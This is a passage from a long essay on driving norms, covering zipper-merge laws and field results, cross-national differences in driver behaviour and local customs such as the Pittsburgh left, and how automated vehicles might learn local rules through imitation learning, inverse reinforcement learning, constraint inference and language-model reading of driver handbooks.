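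Early merging into a single queue depends on conscience and on people like the man in the pickup, because every driver could save time by leaving the queue. That makes it a social norm in Bicchieri's sense, not a convention. With two equal queues, nobody gains by switching lanes, and the remaining sacrifice is small, since each driver in the open lane has to let in only one car. But one driver can't create the second queue alone, and the first few who try look like cheats.

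### What late merging achieves

Advocates of the zipper merge usually cite a figure of 40%. MnDOT says the method shortens the backup by up to 40%, but by the time Utah's legislature debated the matter, The Salt Lake Tribune (2022) was reporting Brammer's claim that it increases traffic speed by up to 40%. These are different benefits. Two hundred cars take up half as much road in two lanes as in one, but the last driver waits just as long unless more cars per hour get past the roadworks. A shorter queue still helps, because it is less likely to block the previous junction or reach back past the warning signs, where drivers aren't expecting stopped traffic.

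Whether more cars get through is less certain. Most of the field results below come from the literature review in the Smart Work Zone Deployment Initiative's *Improving the Effectiveness of Zipper Merge Lane Control in Freeway Work Zones* (2024), a study for nine American states. The Maryland result comes from an evaluation by Kang, Chang and Paracha.

| Field test of late merging | Traffic getting through | Safety |
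|---|---|---|
| Virginia | No significant increase, although drivers did merge later | – |
| Florida | No significant increase; a system that encouraged *early* merging did better than the standard layout | – |
| Michigan (I-94) | Increased, with shorter travel times | No significant difference in crashes |
| Kentucky | Smoother flow, but no conclusive improvement | Nothing conclusive |
| Maryland | Increased | Possibly too many conflicts if the new signs don't fit the existing ones |
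| Kansas | – | Three fewer crashes a week than at a similar site nearby |

Computer simulations suggest one reason for the disagreement. In one, late merging increased traffic flow when three lanes narrowed to one, but when two lanes narrowed to one, it did so only if more than a fifth of the vehicles were heavy. In another, late merging let more traffic through than fixed early-merge signs did, but early merging produced fewer conflicts near the closure when traffic was light.

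The evidence that late merging shortens queues in heavy traffic is good, but the evidence for nearly all its other benefits is mixed. In light traffic, the agencies agree with drivers who merge early. MnDOT advises drivers to move over sooner when traffic is flowing at highway speed. On a Michigan road with about 940 vehicles an hour, the Smart Work Zone Deployment Initiative found that on average fewer than 15% of vehicles used the closing lane, despite zipper-merge signs, and that this did no noticeable harm. Drivers there had no need for the zipper merge, so they weren't necessarily rejecting it.

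### Where taking turns is the law

German law requires drivers to take turns where a lane ends. Under paragraph 7(4) of the road traffic code, reprinted in Forum Verlag's *StVO für die Praxis*, drivers in the continuing lane must let vehicles from the ending lane merge alternately, immediately before the narrowing. Many newcomers still find the rule odd. Kaiserslautern American's *GACO Corner*, a guide for Americans living in Germany, warns them that it "seems like you are cutting in line".

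Austria has almost the same rule, in JUSLINE's *§ 11 StVO 1960*, but its supreme court has limited it. The Oberster Gerichtshof (2005) holds that the continuing lane still has priority when single vehicles meet, or when the first vehicles of two columns meet. A driver whose lane is ending must therefore judge whether the traffic forms two columns before knowing who goes first.

Sometimes a road narrows from both sides, so neither lane is the continuing one. The German motoring club ACE (2022) reported a Federal Court of Justice ruling on two lanes narrowing into one, under the heading of mutual consideration. The traffic code, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung* (2013), opens with that principle. As at the deadlocked T-junction, it requires drivers to cooperate but does not specify who should move.

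According to the car blog tuningblog.eu, the German zipper rule doesn't apply when drivers join a motorway from a ramp; traffic already on the motorway has priority even in a jam, and letting someone in is only a friendly gesture. But a 2017 master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich, *Analyse von Fahrerverhalten in spezifischen urbanen Verkehrssituationen*, analysed videos of one urban ramp and found that the denser and slower the traffic became, the more drivers took turns instead of following the priority rule. Although limited to one site, this is a clear example of a custom that replaces a formal rule only under certain conditions.

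The United States has no national law on the zipper merge (Schmid, 2026, *What Is The Zipper Merge 'Law'*). According to another KSL report, *Hey! That jerk flying by in the closing lane isn't hurting*, at least 34 states encourage it, and Illinois, North Carolina, Ohio and Utah make it law. That is misleading for Illinois, where the new law put the method in the state's driving handbook, according to ABC7 Chicago's *What is the zipper merge?* (2020). The bill, Illinois General Assembly's *SB2038* (2019), refers to "information advising drivers". The state's merging statute, Illinois General Assembly's *Merging traffic*, requires drivers at junctions with merging lanes to adjust their speed and position to avoid a collision, but does not specify who goes first.

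The Utah Legislature's *Vehicle Merger Amendments* (2022) requires drivers to use both lanes and alternate at a "congested merge point", and makes breaking the rule an infraction. The act doesn't define "congested". Brammer said the earlier code was vague but generally made the driver in the ending lane yield indefinitely. Yet the state's transport department had been telling people to take turns since 2014. For eight years, a Utah driver who followed that advice was arguably violating the code and probably annoying other drivers.

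Utah's new law doesn't seem to have settled the dispute over merging. In Hill Air Force Base's *Disregarding new Utah law could cost $750*, a driver describes leaving a queue, driving down a quarter-mile of empty lane and merging at the end, as the law requires. Someone made room, "but I could tell they didn't want to". Enforcement is unlikely to change many minds. Police in Park City told KPCW (2022) that an officer would have to stand at the merge point and watch, and that stopping a car in a backup could make the traffic worse.

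Elsewhere, supporters of the zipper merge are still trying to persuade people to adopt it. A New Jersey bill from January 2026 would order a year-long study of the method, according to LegiPlex's *Bill S2556* (2026). In August, police in Nova Scotia were still urging drivers to use it, according to Healey's *Police urge motorists to zipper merge in highway construction zones* (2026).

### How drivers respond to the advice

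The Smart Work Zone Deployment Initiative surveyed 1,050 drivers in its nine states. Half were unfamiliar with the zipper merge. Only 25% thought it safer than merging early, and 32% thought it better at reducing congestion. When asked which of the two they were comfortable with, 79% chose early merging. More than half of the respondents were 55 or older, and older drivers liked the zipper merge less, so these figures may exaggerate the resistance to it.

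The survey also asked respondents what they would do if they were in the open lane and another driver tried to move in ahead of them. The odds that they would accelerate to keep the other car out, rather than hold their speed, were about twice as high near the closure as they were far upstream under early-merge signs. The increase was nearly the same whether the signs near the closure called for early merging or for taking turns. Official instructions to take turns there evidently don't change how drivers feel about people who merge late.

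Signs change behaviour somewhat, but far less than survey answers suggest. In the survey, the odds of choosing to merge in the last stretch instead of the first were about twice as high with fixed zipper signs as with early-merge signs, and more than 11 times as high when the pictures included two electronic message boards. At three real roadworks in Michigan, a message board nearly a mile ahead raised the share of vehicles in the closing lane by only two to five percentage points, and a second board near the closure added very little. Survey respondents probably read the sign as an instruction and gave the answer it called for, while people on the road also had to think about the driver next to them.

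### An automated vehicle on a ramp

Suppose an automated vehicle is on a ramp beside a lane where cars pass at 10 metres a second, two seconds apart on average. Traffic in the lane has priority. The numbers that follow are invented, but they illustrate the assumptions behind two ways of merging.

The first design waits for a gap of five seconds, long enough that nobody has to brake. If gaps occurred at random, about 8% would be that long. In dense traffic there may be none, because each driver is following the car in front and the gaps are more even. If the vehicle reaches the end of the ramp and stops, it needs a longer gap. Accelerating at 2 metres per second squared, it takes five seconds to match the traffic's speed and covers 25 metres while the car behind covers 50. That difference adds about 2.5 seconds to the gap it needs, and only about 2% of random gaps last at least 7.5 seconds.

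This vehicle waits for a long enough gap, on the assumption that local drivers will insist on their priority and that a gap will eventually come. It does nothing illegal and doesn't risk anyone's safety by relying on other drivers to give way, which is a serious advantage. But at the Munich ramp it would miss gaps that other drivers were willing to give it, while the queue behind it grew. At a German lane closure the same caution would make little sense, because the law there entitles the vehicle to a turn.

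Under the other design, the car indicates early, matches the speed of the traffic and edges towards the line, ready to pull back. This approach relies on local drivers reading the move as a request, enough of them granting it, and those who refuse doing so visibly. How much the car can infer from their response depends on the local norm.

Suppose half of the drivers in a town make room for a car that edges over. Within a second, 80% of those drivers slow down, as do 5% of the others for unrelated reasons. If the vehicle detects the car behind the gap slowing down, there is a 94% chance that the driver is letting it in (0.40 out of 0.425). In a town where only a fifth of drivers make room, the chance is 80% (0.16 out of 0.20). Both figures exceed the 77% that the crossing game required, but neither reaches the 97% needed when a crash is ten times as bad. Under that higher standard, the vehicle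 should keep watching until the gap has widened.

A vehicle that applied the first town's assumptions in the second would be wrong about a slowing car one time in five, rather than the roughly one time in 17 those assumptions imply.

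## How road norms differ between regions

The two towns in that example were invented, but drivers in real places also differ in how readily they yield, honk and break speed limits. Researchers have mostly compared them by asking drivers about their own driving, and less often by watching the same kind of crossing in two countries. Local customs, such as who moves first when a particular light turns green, matter most to a newcomer, but there tends to be the least data on them.

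### What drivers say about themselves

Many cross-national surveys use the Driver Behaviour Questionnaire, which asks people how often they commit violations and errors. *Cross-cultural differences in driving behaviours* (Özkan, Lajunen and colleagues, 2006) compared the answers of 242 drivers from each of six countries, matched by age and sex. The table gives the average score for five of the 19 questions, on a scale from 0 (never) to 5 (nearly all the time). The last column shows how much of the variation in drivers' scores was associated with their country, after adjusting for age, sex and mileage.

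| | Finland | Britain | Netherlands | Greece | Turkey | Iran | Linked to country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honking in annoyance | 1.00 | 1.29 | 1.07 | 2.39 | 1.89 | 1.75 | 12% |
| Speeding on a motorway | 2.16 | 2.41 | 2.31 | 1.31 | 1.29 | 1.35 | 10% |
| Speeding on a residential road | 2.51 | 1.69 | 1.88 | 1.18 | 1.44 | 2.12 | 9% |
| Pulling out so far that a driver with priority has to stop | 0.34 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 6% |
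| Pushing in at the last minute | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 1.15 | 5% |

These countries rank differently depending on the driving behaviour. Greek drivers honked in annoyance the most but reported the least speeding on residential roads. British drivers were the most likely to say they forced their way out of a junction, even though Britain had far fewer road deaths than Turkey in 2001 (7.5 per billion vehicle-kilometres, compared with 73).

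Country accounted for at most 12% of the variation on any question. Nearly all the rest was variation between drivers in the same country, though some of it must be noise, because people are careless when they answer vague questions about frequency. The samples also weren't nationally representative. All the Greek drivers came from Crete, and the research assistants in Iran found some of their drivers through their own social networks.

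Drivers' answers about speeding may not reflect how much they actually speed. Northern Europeans reported more speeding than Greeks and Turks, as did Finns and Swedes in a 2011 comparison summarised in *The relationships between cultural variables, law enforcements and driver behaviours* (Üzümcüoğlu, Özkan and Lajunen). But when Warner, Ozkan and Lajunen (2009), in *Cross-cultural differences in drivers' speed choice*, asked 219 Swedish and 252 Turkish drivers about *keeping* to the limit, the Swedes said they did so more of the time. To reconcile these results, Özkan and colleagues suggest that drivers in Turkey may not regard speeding as a serious offence, because traffic on many roads there moves much faster than the limit. If so, answers to a questionnaire about violations depend partly on what people count as a violation.

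Warner and colleagues also asked drivers about the social pressure they felt to comply, which is close to what Bicchieri calls a normative expectation. The Swedes felt more of this pressure. Surveys rarely give such direct evidence that two countries differ in what drivers expect of each other.

Similar driving behaviour can mean different things in different regions. The designer Don Norman described how drivers in Mexico City in the 1950s entered roundabouts by avoiding eye contact. Other drivers yielded because they believed they hadn't been seen, which left them responsible for avoiding a crash. Norman thought most Americans wouldn't tolerate this. De Winter, Onkhar and Dodou (2025) tested the idea in *Cross-national differences in drivers' eye contact and traffic violations* by showing a picture of a busy roundabout to 3,857 people in 20 countries. Only 6% of Mexicans described using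 Norman's trick, compared with 3% of Americans, a difference that could be due to chance. The two groups also reported about the same amount of eye contact but explained it differently. Mexicans more often looked at other drivers to ask for a gap, while Americans more often thought eye contact unnecessary because they could rely on other cars' indicators and movement.

Mexico had the highest average for aggressive violations in that survey and Sweden the lowest. But the gap between Mexicans and Americans on honking in annoyance was only about a third of a standard deviation (a measure of how much individual drivers vary), so the two groups overlap heavily.

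Drivers may also misjudge how aggressive other drivers are. In *Cross-cultural differences in driver aggression, aberrant, and positive driver behaviors*, a survey of 743 people in five countries, drivers in every country except Russia rated others as more aggressive than themselves. Some of that gap is presumably self-flattery. But if people do overestimate others' aggression, some may be driving defensively, or aggressively, to match a norm that doesn't exist.

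### What observers have recorded

*Cultural influence of social information use in pedestrian road-crossing behaviours* (Pelé, Bellut and colleagues, 2017) reports a much larger difference among pedestrians. The researchers filmed people at three sites with lights in Strasbourg and four in Nagoya, all on roads with a 50 km/h limit. Across 5,445 crossings, people crossed against the red light 41.9% of the time in Strasbourg and 2.1% of the time in Nagoya. Among people who reached the kerb while the light was red, the figures were 76.3% and 5.7%.

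*Culture Influences Pedestrian Behavior at Crosswalks, Study Says* (Miller, 2013) describes an earlier study that found red-light crossing rates of 67% in Strasbourg and 7% in the Japanese city of Inuyama, at sites with nearly the same width, traffic and speed limit. Gaps this large are unlikely to come from the choice of crossings. Drivers approaching a green light should expect people in the road in central Strasbourg, but mostly needn't in Nagoya.

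Pelé and colleagues think Japanese pedestrians wait because they fear criticism more than a fine, but they didn't interview anyone. If they are right, waiting would be a norm in Bicchieri's sense. Japanese pedestrians were also half as likely as French ones to follow someone else across on red.

The best material on drivers is aerial video. In *INTERACTION Dataset*, Zhan, Sun and colleagues (2019) published the paths of about 40,000 vehicles at 11 sites, most of them filmed by drone. They chose three roundabouts, one each in the United States, Germany and China, with similar rules that require entering drivers to yield to those already inside. They also included two zipper merges, one on a German city street and one at a Chinese motorway entrance.

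*INTERACTION* provides recordings for others to analyse and doesn't measure a cultural difference. Its sites are hard to compare because their traffic differs. The published counts work out to about 24 vehicles a minute at the American roundabout, 20 at the German one and 9 at the Chinese one, so drivers entering the Chinese roundabout would have met fewer cars to yield to, whatever the local norm.

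*Socially-Compatible Behavior Design of Autonomous Vehicles with Verification on Real Human Data* (2020) used these recordings to infer whether drivers were acting on egoism, courtesy or confidence about what others would do. Among drivers entering past a yield sign, courtesy accounted for 31% of behaviour at the American roundabout and 14% at the German one. Inside the roundabouts, drivers in the two countries behaved similarly. The analysis also covered a second American roundabout, with stop signs at every entrance, where entering drivers were much more courteous than at the one with yield signs. Because the two American roundabouts differed so much, data from one German roundabout can't show how Germans drive in general.

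Expectations about merging differ too. *Towards Understanding Worldwide Cross-cultural Differences in Implicit Driving Cues* (2024), a review, reports that people in Britain expect a car on a motorway slip road to speed up above all, whereas people in Germany clearly prefer it to slow down. A driver used to one of these habits could easily misjudge the other. For example, someone who expects the merging car to speed up may leave room in front just as its driver brakes to go behind. The review also says that drivers on main roads in China commonly slow to let in cars from side roads, even when the drivers on the main road have priority, but it gives no figure for how often.

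### Customs of one city or one road

Some customs are too local for any national survey to pick up. The best-known American example is the Pittsburgh left. Two drivers face each other at a red light, one going straight and the other turning left. When the light turns green, the law requires the turning driver to yield, but by custom the driver going straight waits and lets the first left-turner through. Any other left-turners wait for a gap. Claims Journal's *Teaching Self-Driving Cars Quirky Rules of the Road a Challenge* calls this a courtesy to one oncoming car and says that drivers in Boston do it too.

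The custom probably lasts because a delay of a second or two on one side of the road can free a whole queue on the other. On a street with one lane each way and no green arrow, a driver waiting to turn left can block everyone behind. But the arrangement between the two drivers can endanger pedestrians crossing the side road, who often get their walk signal just as the turning driver hurries towards them.

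Not everyone in Pittsburgh accepts the custom. In *Driverless cars might follow the rules of the road*, the sociolinguist Abdesalam Soudi (2018) describes making a quick Pittsburgh left in front of an automated vehicle and getting a disapproving look from the person inside. The vehicle let Soudi turn, but Soudi writes that some human drivers would have been tempted to lurch forward or honk. The vehicle's behaviour does not show that it was programmed to allow for the custom, because a vehicle that simply waits for the junction to clear would have done the same.

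Near Ann Arbor, Michigan, drivers regularly cross a double yellow line during rush hour to queue for a left turn onto a freeway, although this is illegal. A driver who obeys the law presumably has to wait in the lane that others use to go straight. Claims Journal reports the custom only for rush hours, so someone who crossed the line on an empty road at noon couldn't claim to be following it.

A honk can also have a local grammar. In Morocco, where Soudi grew up, a driver who overtakes honks three times:

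1. before passing, to ask for the other driver's cooperation
2. while passing, to show progress
3. after passing, as thanks.

Drivers in Cairo use four short honks and a long one to tell an inattentive driver to open their eyes. Soudi expects American drivers to find such honking confusing or rude. Özkan and colleagues write that honking clearly signals aggression in Scandinavia, while drivers in southern Europe and Iran use the horn for many messages, including thanks. Frequent honking at a Moroccan roadside would therefore not indicate much anger.

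The evidence for these city and roadside customs is weaker than the survey evidence. It comes from journalists and residents, and doesn't include counts of how many drivers follow each custom or how often. These reports are enough to show that the customs exist, but a driver deciding whether to rely on one would need to know how many others follow it.

### Why places differ

Across 37 countries, Üzümcüoğlu and colleagues found that enforcement had no significant effect on traffic violations once they accounted for national income. They compared experts' ratings of how well each country enforced five traffic laws with drivers' own reports of violations. Before they accounted for income, drivers in countries with better enforcement reported fewer violations other than speeding, with correlations between −0.34 and −0.62.

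Policing may still reduce violations. Richer countries had both better-rated enforcement and fewer violations, and 37 countries are too few to separate the effects of such closely related factors. The experts' ratings are also subjective. Drivers even reported slightly more speeding where experts thought the speed laws were well enforced, perhaps because people notice their own speeding more when they might be fined for it.

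The effect of cultural values is also hard to isolate. In the same study, countries with more individualistic cultures had fewer non-speeding violations, even after allowing for income. A second analysis linked egalitarian values to more violations, which surprised the researchers. But egalitarianism alone was associated with fewer violations, and the association reversed only when the analysis also included income and six other values, several of which overlap heavily. With data from at most 34 countries, this is weak evidence. Individual drivers' attitudes don't explain much either. *A Comparison of Road Traffic Culture, Risk Assessment and Speeding Predictors* (2012) found that cultural variables predicted speeding and rule violations only weakly in Norway and Turkey, though somewhat better in Turkey.

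The evidence for road design is more direct because design varies within a country. In Pelé and colleagues' recordings, pedestrians crossed on red less often where there were more lanes. At the American roundabouts, drivers entered differently at stop signs than at yield signs. Design may also explain some national differences. De Winter and colleagues found that people in richer countries were more likely to call eye contact unnecessary (a correlation of 0.61 with national income), and they suggest that better markings, lights and layouts leave road users less to negotiate.

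The mix of vehicles also affects how driving differs between regions. *StylePredict* (2020) analysed recorded traffic in the United States, China, India and Singapore, and found more weaving, overtaking and sudden lane changes in India and China, where traffic was denser and more varied. Both countries have many two- and three-wheelers, which are more prone to these manoeuvres. So a camera in an Indian city may record more weaving partly because it records more motorcycles, and this weaving is little evidence of what Indian car drivers approve of.

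Putting people from different places on the same road is a better way to separate the causes. *Can infrastructure improvements mitigate unsafe traffic safety culture* used a simulator to compare British drivers, Nigerians who had driven in Britain and Nigerians who had not. Each group drove on roads with a lot of infrastructure and roads with little. If all three groups drive differently when the road changes, the road is responsible. A difference between groups on the same road must come from the drivers, and if the Nigerians with British experience fall in between, some of that difference is probably learned. Such designs are still uncommon enough that Budak, Brijs and colleagues (2026), in *Culture, Climate, and Speed*, a simulator study of Türkiye and Belgium, say little is known about how cultural values and perceptions of the driving environment combine to influence speeding.

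Some differences may have no such cause, so correlations with income or enforcement couldn't explain them. The crossing game has two stable outcomes, so two towns with the same roads, laws, police and values could settle on different customs because of who happened to go first years ago. Pelé and colleagues allow for this, noting that social conventions can emerge from local interactions, in which case neither alternative is better.

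### A national average is not a norm

National averages hide differences between drivers in the same country. Across the 20 countries in de Winter and colleagues' survey, the average for aggressive violations had a correlation of 0.76 with the rate of road deaths. But among the 6,006 individual drivers surveyed by de Winter and Dodou in *National correlates of self-reported traffic violations across 41 countries*, violations and accidents had a correlation of only 0.26. The surveys used different measures, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but averages do tend to produce stronger correlations because they remove this individual variation.

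It also removes the differences between junctions. In the roadside counts described earlier, most drivers slowed for pedestrians at a zebra crossing in Munich, none did at a mid-block spot there, and the Leeds junction fell in between. A researcher who compared Leeds with only one of the Munich sites would conclude that German drivers are more considerate than British ones if that site was the zebra crossing, and less considerate if it was the mid-block spot. Pedestrians had priority at the zebra crossing and drivers had it in Leeds, which probably explains more of the difference than nationality does.

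Suppose that in some country 10% of drivers ignore the priority rule at half of the junctions, and 90% ignore it at the other half. The national average is 50%, although no junction has that rate. This is well above the crossing game's threshold of about 23%, so a driver with legal priority who relied on the average would wait at every junction. Waiting would be sensible where 90% of drivers ignore the rule, but would needlessly hold up the traffic behind where only 10% do.

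The time of day can matter just as much, as it does at the double yellow line near Ann Arbor and on the Munich ramp, where drivers took turns more often as traffic slowed. A national figure is still better than nothing on the first day in a new country, but it should count for very little after a few hundred encounters at a particular junction.

### What a newcomer has to learn

Drivers who visit another country tend to go through three phases. The first is irritation, when other people's driving seems wrong or rude. The second is adaptation, when they gradually adjust to the unwritten rules without noticing. The third is consolidation, when the rules seem obvious, even if they can't state some of them precisely. This sequence is based on common experience rather than measurements, but it fits the local customs well.

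A driver who has just moved to Pittsburgh might brake hard and honk when the light turns green and an oncoming car turns left in front of them. This looks like a violation to the newcomer, who can't know that the other driver expected to be let through. After several such mornings, the newcomer starts to pause at green lights. They have learned who yields, but perhaps not how many cars to let through, and the drivers behind will soon object if they wait for a second and a third.

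Drivers also have to learn where the custom doesn't apply. It doesn't apply at junctions with a green arrow for left turns, and outside the region, a driver who turns left at the start of a green light may meet an oncoming driver who doesn't know the custom. This mistake is most likely once the habit is established and no longer feels local. Software trained in one city can make the same mistake in another.

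Visitors also have to relearn hand signals. People in Japan and around the Mediterranean beckon with the palm facing down, which means "go away" in Germany and Britain. A visitor who misreads the signal will stop when invited to go, and the local driving code won't explain what the gesture means.

Consolidation also makes local drivers unreliable teachers. They can say that they let people turn left, but may never have put into words how long they wait, for whom, or what they look for before moving. A newcomer has to work out much of this from how local drivers behave and how they react when somebody gets it wrong.

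## How a machine can infer a local norm

Software can learn local customs from the same evidence a human newcomer uses. Some of the main methods produce only a habit, while others produce an explicit rule with a probability attached. All of them are better at detecting what drivers usually do than what drivers expect of one another.

### Copying what drivers do

Imitation learning trains a system to reproduce the actions that people took in recorded situations. In driving, each recording pairs what a driver could see with what the driver did next. Training adjusts a neural network until its predicted path is close to the one the driver took. The result is a policy, a function that takes in the current scene and returns a path for the next few seconds. If drivers in the recordings pause at green lights to let an oncoming car turn left, a network with enough examples should pause too, without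 anyone having to state the rule.

In *Urban Driving with Conditional Imitation Learning* (2019), engineers at Wayve, a London company, used this method to drive a real car on dense city streets. Their system followed a route the user had chosen, and they tested such policies over 35 km of public road.

A policy of this kind copies behavior without the reasons for it. At the Athens junction described earlier, drivers who passed the stop sign ahead of a priority car mostly did so when someone else, such as a pedestrian, was already blocking that car. A network that learned the move but not its connection to the blocked car would pull out at the wrong moments.

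The method also needs a lot of data. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on 3,200 nine-second scenes from Singapore and ran it in a simulation of the city's traffic, where it reached its destination only 55% of the time. One reason is that small errors accumulate. A car that drifts slightly off the human path ends up in a position no recorded driver was in, so its next prediction is worse.

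A machine that learns by copying human drivers also copies their offences. Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, consider this kind of training the main reason automated vehicles break traffic laws. Human drivers have to pass a knowledge test, but the training includes no comparable statement of what the law requires. They support their claim about the cause with a list of incidents, which shows that violations happen but not why.

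### Working back to motives

Inverse reinforcement learning uses people's actions to infer what they were trying to achieve or avoid. It needs recorded behaviour and a model of the choices each driver had and where those choices would have led. A reward function is a formula that scores outcomes such as time saved or hard braking, and the computer searches for one that rates the recorded choices as good. A planner can then apply the formula at junctions nobody has recorded, which is the method's main advantage over copying. The analysis of courtesy at American and German roundabouts used this general kind of inference.

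Many formulas fit the same behaviour. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the extreme case of a formula that scores every outcome as zero, which fits any behaviour because it makes all behaviour equally good. More realistically, a driver in Pittsburgh who waits at a green light for an oncoming car to turn left may be courteous, afraid of a crash or keen to avoid a honk. These motives lead to the same action at that light but to different actions when the other driver is clearly waiting too.

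A common remedy is to assume that people choose better options more often, but not always. In the version Scobee and Sastry use, which comes from Ziebart and colleagues, the probability that someone takes a path *ξ* with reward *R*(*ξ*) is

P(*ξ*) = e^*R*(*ξ*) / *Z*

where *Z* is the sum of e^*R* over all possible paths, so that the probabilities add up to 1. This makes the mathematical problem well defined. It doesn't reveal a motive that never made a difference in the recordings.

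### Finding the rule behind a detour

A flat prohibition is awkward to express as a formula that weighs benefits against drawbacks, and, as Bicchieri noted, it is also hard to observe. Constraint inference deals with this by predicting what people would have done without the prohibition, then finding the rule that explains why they avoided the easier option.

Scobee and Sastry's program starts with a list of possible positions and actions, a simple goal such as taking the shortest route, and a set of recorded paths. It calculates what share of the expected paths each candidate prohibition would rule out. It rejects any candidate that a recorded path violates, adopts the remaining candidate that rules out the most expected paths, and repeats until another prohibition would hardly improve the fit. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which builds on this work, calls the search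 greedy because each step takes the largest immediate gain. The output is a list of places, actions or features that people seem to treat as off limits.

Suppose drivers can cut through a side street (reward −1) or go the long way round (reward −3), where both rewards are invented for illustration. By the formula above, a driver with no rule to obey takes the side street 88% of the time and goes round 12% of the time. The chance that five drivers in a row all go round is therefore about 1 in 40,000 if there is no rule, but it is certain if the side street is banned. Seeing five drivers do this is strong evidence of a ban, as long as the assumed rewards are right.

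If a sixth driver takes the side street, the program has to discard the ban, whatever the other five did, because a ban gives that path a probability of zero. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that the program can learn a constraint only if every recorded path respects it, which is a severe limitation on the road. At the unsigned Belgian junction, drivers didn't consistently follow either the priority rule or the contrary custom, so the program would have learned neither.

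In a simulated 9-by-9 grid with 100 recorded paths, the program found most of the real constraints. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because the goal was to the right and few paths would have included that move anyway. With fewer than ten paths and a lenient stopping rule, it inferred many false constraints. In a second test, the researchers first learned which paths people preferred when crossing an empty floor, then recorded 16 volunteers walking round an obstacle on it. The program correctly inferred that something was in the middle, but it also marked three clear spots as forbidden.

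The method would have produced the same map if the floor had been empty and the volunteers had avoided the middle out of respect for something painted there. It finds where people don't go, and someone has to establish separately whether a wall, a law or a custom is keeping them out. People may also stay away because they fear an accident. A driver who refuses a narrow gap may be following a custom, or may just doubt that the car will fit. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) extends the method to situations with uncertain outcomes and estimates people's tolerance for risk along with the constraints.

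### Weighing candidate rules

Bayesian rule induction can tolerate exceptions, because a violation makes a rule less probable without ruling it out. A program starts with a list of candidate rules, an initial probability for each, and a model of what people would do if they considered only their own interests. For every action it observes, it compares how likely that action would be with and without a given rule in force, and raises or lowers the rule's probability accordingly.

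Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, tested this in a simulated orchard. Agents gather apples, which grow back more slowly as a nearby river gets dirty. Three experienced agents followed five norms, such as staying off other agents' land when it has apples on it and, for agents with that job, cleaning the river once it is more than 30% dirty. A newcomer was given a list of 68 candidate rules and watched the experienced agents for 300 steps. By the end, it had identified an average of 83% of the real norms with at least 95% confidence. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan say that earlier programs, which learned by trial and error without explicit rules, took millions of steps.

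But the newcomer also adopted many rules that didn't exist. It had roughly four correct rules and nine false ones, so only 32% were real. Watching for longer had lowered this share. After 75 steps it was 47%, although the newcomer had found only a quarter of the norms by then.

Some false rules came from what Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan call "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions". For example, the newcomer inferred that nobody may move while the river is more than 55% dirty. The cleaners never let it get that dirty, so nobody had the chance to break the supposed rule. A vehicle that had observed a street only when it was empty could likewise infer that honking there is forbidden. Other false rules overlapped with real ones. A river that is over 40% dirty is also over 30% dirty, and because the program updated each rule separately, it counted the same evidence toward both.

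The newcomer also failed to learn a real duty because the duty was hard to perform. Farmers were supposed to pay their cleaner in apples, but they had to run after the cleaner to do it and often failed. The newcomer ended up only 40% confident that the duty existed. Similarly, a driver who wants to let someone merge but doesn't because a lorry is close behind looks much like a driver who doesn't recognise the custom.

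The program also assumes that everyone else already knows the norms. This simplifies the calculation, but it is false of drivers, many of whom had never heard of Britain's new rule on giving way to pedestrians. The program detects a norm mainly when people act against their own interests. A driver who waits because the other car obviously isn't going to stop gives up nothing by waiting, so a custom that works as a convention may provide little evidence of this kind.

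Another experiment had no experienced agents. Three newcomers watched each other, tried out rules they thought might exist, and gradually became confident of the same ones. Many of these rules served no purpose. A fleet of automated vehicles that learned largely from its own cars might likewise develop customs that no human driver shares.

### Reading the rules

The methods so far ignore the local driver's handbook, which every learner driver uses. *Driving Everywhere with Large Language Model Policy Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents LLaDA, a system that gives the handbook to a language model, GPT-4. LLaDA's input is four pieces of text: the current plan, the handbook, a description of the scene, and a description of anything unexpected, such as a honk. GPT-4 picks one or two keywords, the system retrieves the handbook paragraphs that contain them, and GPT-4 rewrites the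 plan to comply with those paragraphs.

In one example, a driver from California is in the left lane of a German autobahn and "keeps getting honked at" by the cars behind. LLaDA advises moving right, because the left lane is for overtaking and faster traffic. In another, crossing traffic honks at a car about to turn right on red in New York, and LLaDA cancels the turn, which the city generally prohibits.

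Li and colleagues showed eight such cases to 24 people. About 70% of the answers rated the advice as strictly following the relevant law, and 83% rated it as very or extremely helpful. LLaDA barely improved how a planner trained on Singapore data drove in Boston. The average distance from the human driver's path fell from 0.63 to 0.62 metres, and the collision rate fell from 0.58% to 0.56%. In 2024 the system was also too slow to run while a car was driving itself, and it depended on accurate descriptions of the scene.

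A more basic problem for learning customs is that LLaDA responds to a honk by looking for a formal rule. Suppose a visitor to Pittsburgh sets off promptly at a green light, cuts off a car that was about to turn left, and gets a honk. The handbook says that the turning driver must yield and doesn't contain the custom that prompted the honk, so LLaDA would presumably leave the visitor's driving unchanged.

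Even finding the right formal rule can be hard for a machine. Jian and colleagues divided five Chinese legal documents into 310 provisions and asked a language model which of 227 categories of traffic situation each one covers. Without special training, the model found 96% of the correct categories, but only 19% of the ones it chose were correct. For example, it linked any mention of traffic lights to junctions and crosswalks because these usually occur together. The researchers then trained a short set of numerical cues for each category. This raised the share of correct choices to 76%, and the model still found 95% of the correct categories.

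That system covers only written law, but knowing the law in detail helps in finding customs that contradict it. A program that can work out what the code requires at a junction can pick out the places where drivers regularly do something else. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest that language models could also supply the starting probabilities for Bayesian rule induction. A model trained on what residents write about driving in Pittsburgh could give the left-turn custom a high probability before the vehicle reaches its first junction there.

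### Common but disliked

Most local people may object to a departure from the formal rules even when it happens regularly. *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* (Yang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) provides a clear example. Its experiment is also one of the few controlled tests of how drivers react to a car that has learned from other drivers.

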